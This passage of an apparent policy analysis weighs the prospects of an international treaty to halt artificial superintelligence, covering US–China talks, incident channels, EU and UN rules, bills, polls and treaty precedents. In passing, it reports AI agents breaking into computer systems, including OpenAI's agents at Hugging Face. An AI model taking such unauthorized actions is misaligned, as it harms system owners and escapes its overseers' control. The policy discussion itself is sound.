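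The comparison is convincing if the alternative is an unrestrained race that ends in a controllable ASI. It is weaker if the alternative is something like national laws that limit what companies may do with powerful AI, because such laws could disperse power without a global inspectorate. A halt would prevent a future tyranny based on ASI, but it would leave existing models running, and the treaty would do little to stop a government from using them to read its citizens' messages.

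The surveillance would at first be narrower than critics may fear. Few households could afford sixteen H100s, so inspectors would visit companies, universities and government laboratories, not homes. The threat to privacy would grow if better algorithms forced the parties to monitor smaller and smaller computers, or if officials kept widening the list of forbidden research. The draft lets officials change the size threshold and the list without a formal amendment, subject to the council's veto. A fixed minimum size, below which inspectors could never look, would protect ordinary people's privacy, but cheats would then know exactly how small to keep each machine.

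## What governments and the public support

Only governments could create an inspectorate with such powers. By December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to discuss AI risks and to set up a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. Neither measure limits what anyone may train, build or research.

### How the talks started

American and Chinese leaders first discussed AI's dangers in Woodside, California, in 2023. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), American officials went to Switzerland the next year hoping to discuss runaway AI, but the Chinese delegation treated the subject as almost theoretical and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said China naturally regards any American proposal for restrictions as "a trap".

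The suspicion is understandable, since a halt might preserve the United States' lead in AI, and the United States already restricts the chips China can buy. Still, in November 2024 the two countries agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons.

The Trump administration at first showed little interest in continuing the talks. It changed its mind in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed the US and Chinese governments with its ability to break into computer systems. In May, Beijing confirmed that the two governments would hold a formal dialogue (South China Morning Post, 2026). But just before that month's summit, the policy researcher Aalok Mehta told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI.

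### The September summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed to a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next round in November, and to a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House announced the same two measures but called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents".

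The difference in names could cause confusion. Donald Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). The White House said he and Xi Jinping had agreed to use his term, but China's official texts still use "AI". Trump uses "SI" to mean AI in general, including today's chatbots, so the dialogue is not a negotiation about ASI in particular. A treaty that banned "super intelligence" in his sense would ban products that millions of people already use.

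Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, leads the AI dialogue with Chinese vice premier He Lifeng. They had held a first session by the time of the summit, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. Both men also lead their countries' trade talks, which gives them authority and concessions to offer, but a dispute over tariffs or chips could also hold up work on AI safety. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, recommend leaving export controls out of the dialogue and sending technical experts along with senior officials. They want a modest exchange of good practice and advise against anything resembling arms control.

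Neither the U.S. nor the Chinese government has publicly defined what counts as an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, adds that it is unclear what each side would have to tell the other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face in July. He said both governments would first have to require their own companies to report such incidents, then agree on which were serious enough to pass on.

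Such a channel could stop one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack. It would do little to expose a secret project, because a government hiding one would not report its accidents.

### What happened in November

On 11 November the U.S. Treasury released remarks in which Secretary Scott Bessent described an alert channel with China for serious incidents, but he gave no starting date. He also said the two governments planned to share their methods for evaluating advanced models and testing them before release, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026). Shared testing methods could be more useful to a future treaty than the alert channel, since inspectors from both countries would need to agree on what a test result meant.

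Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that both leaders favored "at least minimum guardrails" but said "we didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). China's account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi called for closer communication on AI safety and for AI to remain under human control, but it doesn't mention guardrails or the alert channel.

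The next day Bessent described a further understanding about military AI in a television interview, reported in the Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes". He then said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". These are different promises, because the second would let a machine choose targets once a person had started the operation.

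According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the understanding. Without a text, nobody can say which version China accepted, or whether it would describe the understanding the same way. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that unless governments define which decisions people must make, commanders under pressure could start to rely on what the machine recommends. A person would still be involved, but might only approve the machine's recommendation.

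| Measure | Position by early December 2026 | Does it limit AI development? |
|---|---|---|
| US–China dialogue | First session held in September | No |
| Incident channel | Agreed in September, in preparation in November | No |
| Sharing of testing methods | Planned | No |
| "Minimum guardrails" | Mentioned by Trump, undefined | No |
| People involved in military decisions | Described by Bessent, no written text | No, it concerns use |
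| American controls on chip exports | In force, tightened on 16 November | Yes, but only for China, and without its consent |

The only measure in the table that slows development is US export controls on China. These controls may make a treaty harder to negotiate, because they give China reason to see limits on AI as a way to keep it behind. The United States could offer to ease them in return for Chinese restraint, but the extra chips would make it more dangerous if China later abandoned the treaty's limits.

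### The American and Chinese positions

The Trump administration opposes international control of AI. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said the dialogue must not drift towards global governance and rejected "a globalist scheme of control". It also reports that the United States has asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI. In Shenzhen, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" but said people had to watch the technology and be careful with it.

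After returning home from China, Trump said, "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). In terms of the earlier models, he puts the winner's advantage very high. A president who believes this would agree to stop only if he greatly feared losing control or had very good inspections.

Trump prefers voluntary arrangements with companies. On 29 September he signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. According to the Associated Press and other outlets, it provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company. Trump called it morally binding, but no court can enforce it. The auditors could give companies useful practice in letting outsiders examine their work. The accord does not cap the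 size or ability of any model, and it covers no Chinese developer.

China speaks more favorably of international rules. In July 2025 it published a Global AI Governance Action Plan and proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, which it offered to host in Shanghai. Xi says AI must always remain under human control. China could accept that principle and still build an ASI if it believed it could control one, so Xi's statement falls well short of an offer to halt.

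AFP's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that before the September summit, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave SI "exactly where it is" and claimed that China agreed. Xi's remarks were more cautious. The Chinese ambassador in Washington had earlier suggested that the two countries "check brakes before setting off", according to the newsletter aisafetychina. An article from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre in Beijing, recommends starting with misuse by criminals and terrorists. This is probably the easiest subject to agree on, because both governments can restrict other people without restricting themselves.

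### The European Union, the United Nations and smaller states

The European Union has the strictest binding rules of any large market. Under its AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. Its developer must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can order a company to restrict or withdraw a dangerous model. A developer that satisfies these rules can still train a model of any size, and the act exempts military systems.

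In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts on AI and an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Both deal only with non-military AI, and neither can impose limits. When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States and Paraguay cast the only votes against. The United States opposed even a panel that writes reports, so it is unlikely to accept UN inspectors in its data centres under the current administration.

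Smaller states have done more to support limits on autonomous weapons than on ASI. In 2023 more than 30 Latin American and Caribbean countries, meeting in Costa Rica, called for a binding treaty on these weapons. In December 2024, 166 countries voted for a General Assembly resolution to continue work on the subject, and only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against it. These votes show that many governments dislike the idea of machines deciding whom to kill, but not that they would give up more capable civilian AI.

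A coalition of such states could draft a treaty and wait for the great powers to join. The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines began in a similar way, and it has reduced its members' use of landmines even though the United States, China and Russia have never joined. A halt on ASI would achieve much less with partial membership, because the countries outside it would be the ones most able to build ASI.

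### Proposals in legislatures

Some American legislators want much stronger limits on AI than their government does. In November 2026 Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of the House of Representatives, wrote on social media that Congress must urgently pause advanced AI development and ban artificial superintelligence. VOA reports that she was responding to an essay by Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, who found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are.

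Two proposals have become bills in Congress, though neither has become law. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of advanced AI to submit their systems for government testing before release, and would have officials study the risk of ASI. In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a moratorium on new AI data centres until Congress had passed safeguards. The first bill would create something like a licensing system. The second would limit hardware, but developers could still train new models on existing chips.

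By December 2025, more than 100 members of Britain's two houses of Parliament had supported a campaign by the group ControlAI for binding rules on the most powerful AI. They were a minority of members, and supporting a campaign is easier than voting for a law that would reduce jobs or investment.

An American president who wanted a treaty would still need two thirds of the Senate to approve it. In 1999 the Senate rejected a treaty banning nuclear tests, although the United States had signed it and already stopped testing. A president can make some agreements without the Senate, but a successor can abandon them easily, as Trump did with the Iran nuclear deal. China would therefore have to consider how long the United States would keep to an agreement.

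### Public statements by scientists and others

The *Statement on Superintelligence*, organised by the Future of Life Institute in October 2025, calls for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so.

More than 100,000 people have signed the statement. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited researchers in the field, and the Chinese computer scientist Andrew Yao. The former national security adviser Susan Rice and the former Trump strategist Steve Bannon also signed, so people who agree on little else support the idea. But the statement does not cover inspectors, compute limits or penalties, so two signatories could still disagree completely about the MIRI draft.

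The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, from September 2025, asks governments to agree by the end of 2026 on uses and behaviours of AI that are too dangerous to allow, with strong enforcement. More than 200 prominent people signed at the launch, including ten Nobel laureates and some employees of leading AI companies. The call gives examples of possible red lines, such as letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but leaves the choice to governments. By early December 2026, governments had not agreed on a list, so they would almost certainly miss the deadline.

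A red line on behaviour would be easier to accept than a halt, because companies could keep making better models that did not cross it. Letting them continue is also its weakness, because inspectors could test a model's behaviour only after somebody had built it.

### What polls show

Polls find wide support for caution, but few questions resemble the choice that a treaty would involve. The questions in this table are paraphrased.

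| Poll and sponsor | Sample | What it asked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, 2023, for itself | 2,444 American adults | Support for a pause on some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| YouGov, January 2025, for ControlAI | 2,344 British adults | Support for outlawing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, April–May 2025, for the Special Competitive Studies Project | 3,128 American adults | Whether to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly | 80% in favour |
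| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025, for itself | 2,000 American adults | When anyone should develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until proven safe and controllable, or never |
| Ipsos, April–May 2024, for itself | 23,685 adults in 32 countries | Whether AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 83% agreed in China, 39% in the United States |

ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute both campaign for a ban, which is a reason to treat their figures with some care. The Gallup poll is more persuasive because its sponsor, founded by Eric Schmidt to strengthen America's position in technology, had no obvious interest in finding that people would accept slower progress.

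The Ipsos question is about products people use, and a person could like chatbots and still oppose ASI. Ipsos also warns that its Chinese sample is more urban and educated than the country as a whole. But the gap between China and the United States is so large that the Chinese public may still be harder to persuade. Public opinion matters less in a one-party state, but it would probably still affect how much a government could disappoint companies and patients.

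### Why support might not survive the costs

People who say that developers should prove superhuman AI safe are not being asked to give anything up. Their answers would probably change if the question mentioned lower share prices, slower medical progress or the chance that China was cheating. In the same Gallup poll, 79% of Americans said it was important for their country to have more advanced AI than others, so many respondents must have wanted both safety rules that slow AI down and a lead over other countries. Under a treaty, they would have to choose between the two, unless they trusted it to slow China equally.

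Public support for a halt could shrink if people expect it to cost them much, as support for climate policy does. In a 2018 survey by the Associated Press, the research organisation NORC and the University of Chicago, 57% of Americans said they would pay a dollar a month on their electricity bill to fight climate change, but only 23% would pay $40. The costs of a halt would be less visible than a monthly bill, but could be much larger, since AI stocks account for so much of the recent gains in American savings.

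A halt would also be hard to sustain politically because its costs would come before its benefits. Some companies would lose money in the first month, and they already know they would. If the treaty succeeded, voters would never see the catastrophe it had prevented. Support would have to last through several elections in which a candidate could promise to restart growth.

People accept burdensome precautions when they think the danger is real and that others are doing their share, as most did for a time during the COVID-19 lockdowns of 2020. But the lockdowns also showed how quickly patience can run out, and a halt might have to last decades.

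### Existing agreements compared with a halt

The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is the first binding international treaty on AI. It opened for signature in September 2024, and the United States, Britain and the European Union signed on the first day, but China did not. The convention is meant to make the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

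Article 16 of the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence requires each party to assess for itself whether it needs a moratorium or ban on certain uses of AI that it considers incompatible with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. The clause concerns uses, not the training of more capable models. The convention does not cover national defence, and parties need not apply it to activities that protect national security or to most research on systems that are not yet available for use.

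| Instrument | Is it binding? | Who checks compliance? | What it lacks for a halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Yes, for states that ratify it | National bodies, with reports to the other parties | Limits on capability; coverage of defence and most research |
| EU AI Act | Yes, in the EU market | The European Commission, for the largest models | A maximum size; coverage of military AI and other markets |
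| White House accord | No | Company auditors | Limits, penalties and Chinese companies |
| US–China incident channel | Only politically | Nobody | Any restriction on development |

A halt would need a binding limit on development, coverage of military sites, and inspectors whom the other side trusted. None of these instruments has more than one of the three. The European Commission probably has the most relevant experience, because it already has to count training computation and question developers about their models. But it works within a legal system that EU members share, and the United States and China would have no common court or police to enforce a treaty between them.

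### How support might grow

**A serious accident** could change opinion faster than any report. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 frightened both superpowers, and within ten months they had set up a hotline and signed a treaty banning nuclear tests above ground. Five months after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986, states adopted a convention requiring them to tell each other about nuclear accidents.

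These agreements were useful but did not stop the dangerous activity. The superpowers built many more warheads after 1963, and most countries with nuclear power stations kept those stations. AI seems to be following the same pattern so far. Alarm about Mythos revived the talks between the United States and China, and the two governments agreed on an incident channel after the Hugging Face attack. A worse accident might lead to a real limit, persuade each government that it needs better AI to defend itself, or be too serious for anyone to learn from.

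**Confidence-building measures** are small steps that let rivals learn whether they can rely on each other. In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend a standing dialogue modelled partly on the two countries' regular talks about avoiding accidents at sea. They argue that such talks can last if meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides gain something. The staged plan in the MIRI draft depends on early steps like these.

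But China suspended the maritime talks in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024. If a channel closes when relations worsen, the two governments can't use it when they need it most. Officials also need the means to follow up on what their leaders have agreed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and set thresholds, support from leaders produces "a channel rather than a process".

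Small steps could reduce the pressure for larger ones if politicians used them as proof that they had dealt with the problem. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, suggested that September's limited results may be close to the most that current relations allow, according to VOA. He still thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

**Scientific consensus** helped to protect the ozone layer. Scientists reported a hole over Antarctica in 1985. States signed the Montreal Protocol, which restricts the chemicals responsible, in 1987, before researchers had settled every question about the cause. It also helped that companies could make substitutes at a tolerable price. ASI has no full substitute, though specialised medical AI could provide some of its promised benefits.

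Climate change is the less encouraging precedent. Governments set up an international scientific panel in 1988, and it has reported growing certainty ever since, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions have risen by more than half since 1990. AI researchers are also much less united than climate scientists. Hinton and Bengio want a prohibition, while Yann LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with them, doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence.

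Governments could recognize the danger and keep building anyway, as Wang has. Despite his doubts about control, he runs AI development at a company that is trying to build superintelligence. He wants researchers to leave what he calls the default path, but he has not resigned or proposed a treaty.

### Forecasts of a treaty

Most published dates for an agreement come from plans and scenarios rather than predictions. The 2029 agreement in Plan A, for instance, is what the AI Futures Project would like to happen. McGuire's pessimistic remark is closer to a forecast, though he gave no probability or date.

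Past negotiations give a rough idea of how long a treaty might take once governments wanted one. The Montreal Protocol came two and a half years after its framework convention. The partial ban on nuclear tests took nearly five years of talks, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ten years from Ireland's first proposal, and the Chemical Weapons Convention more than a decade. If serious negotiations on a halt began in 2027 and took as long as these, states would sign between 2029 and the late 2030s, after OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher.
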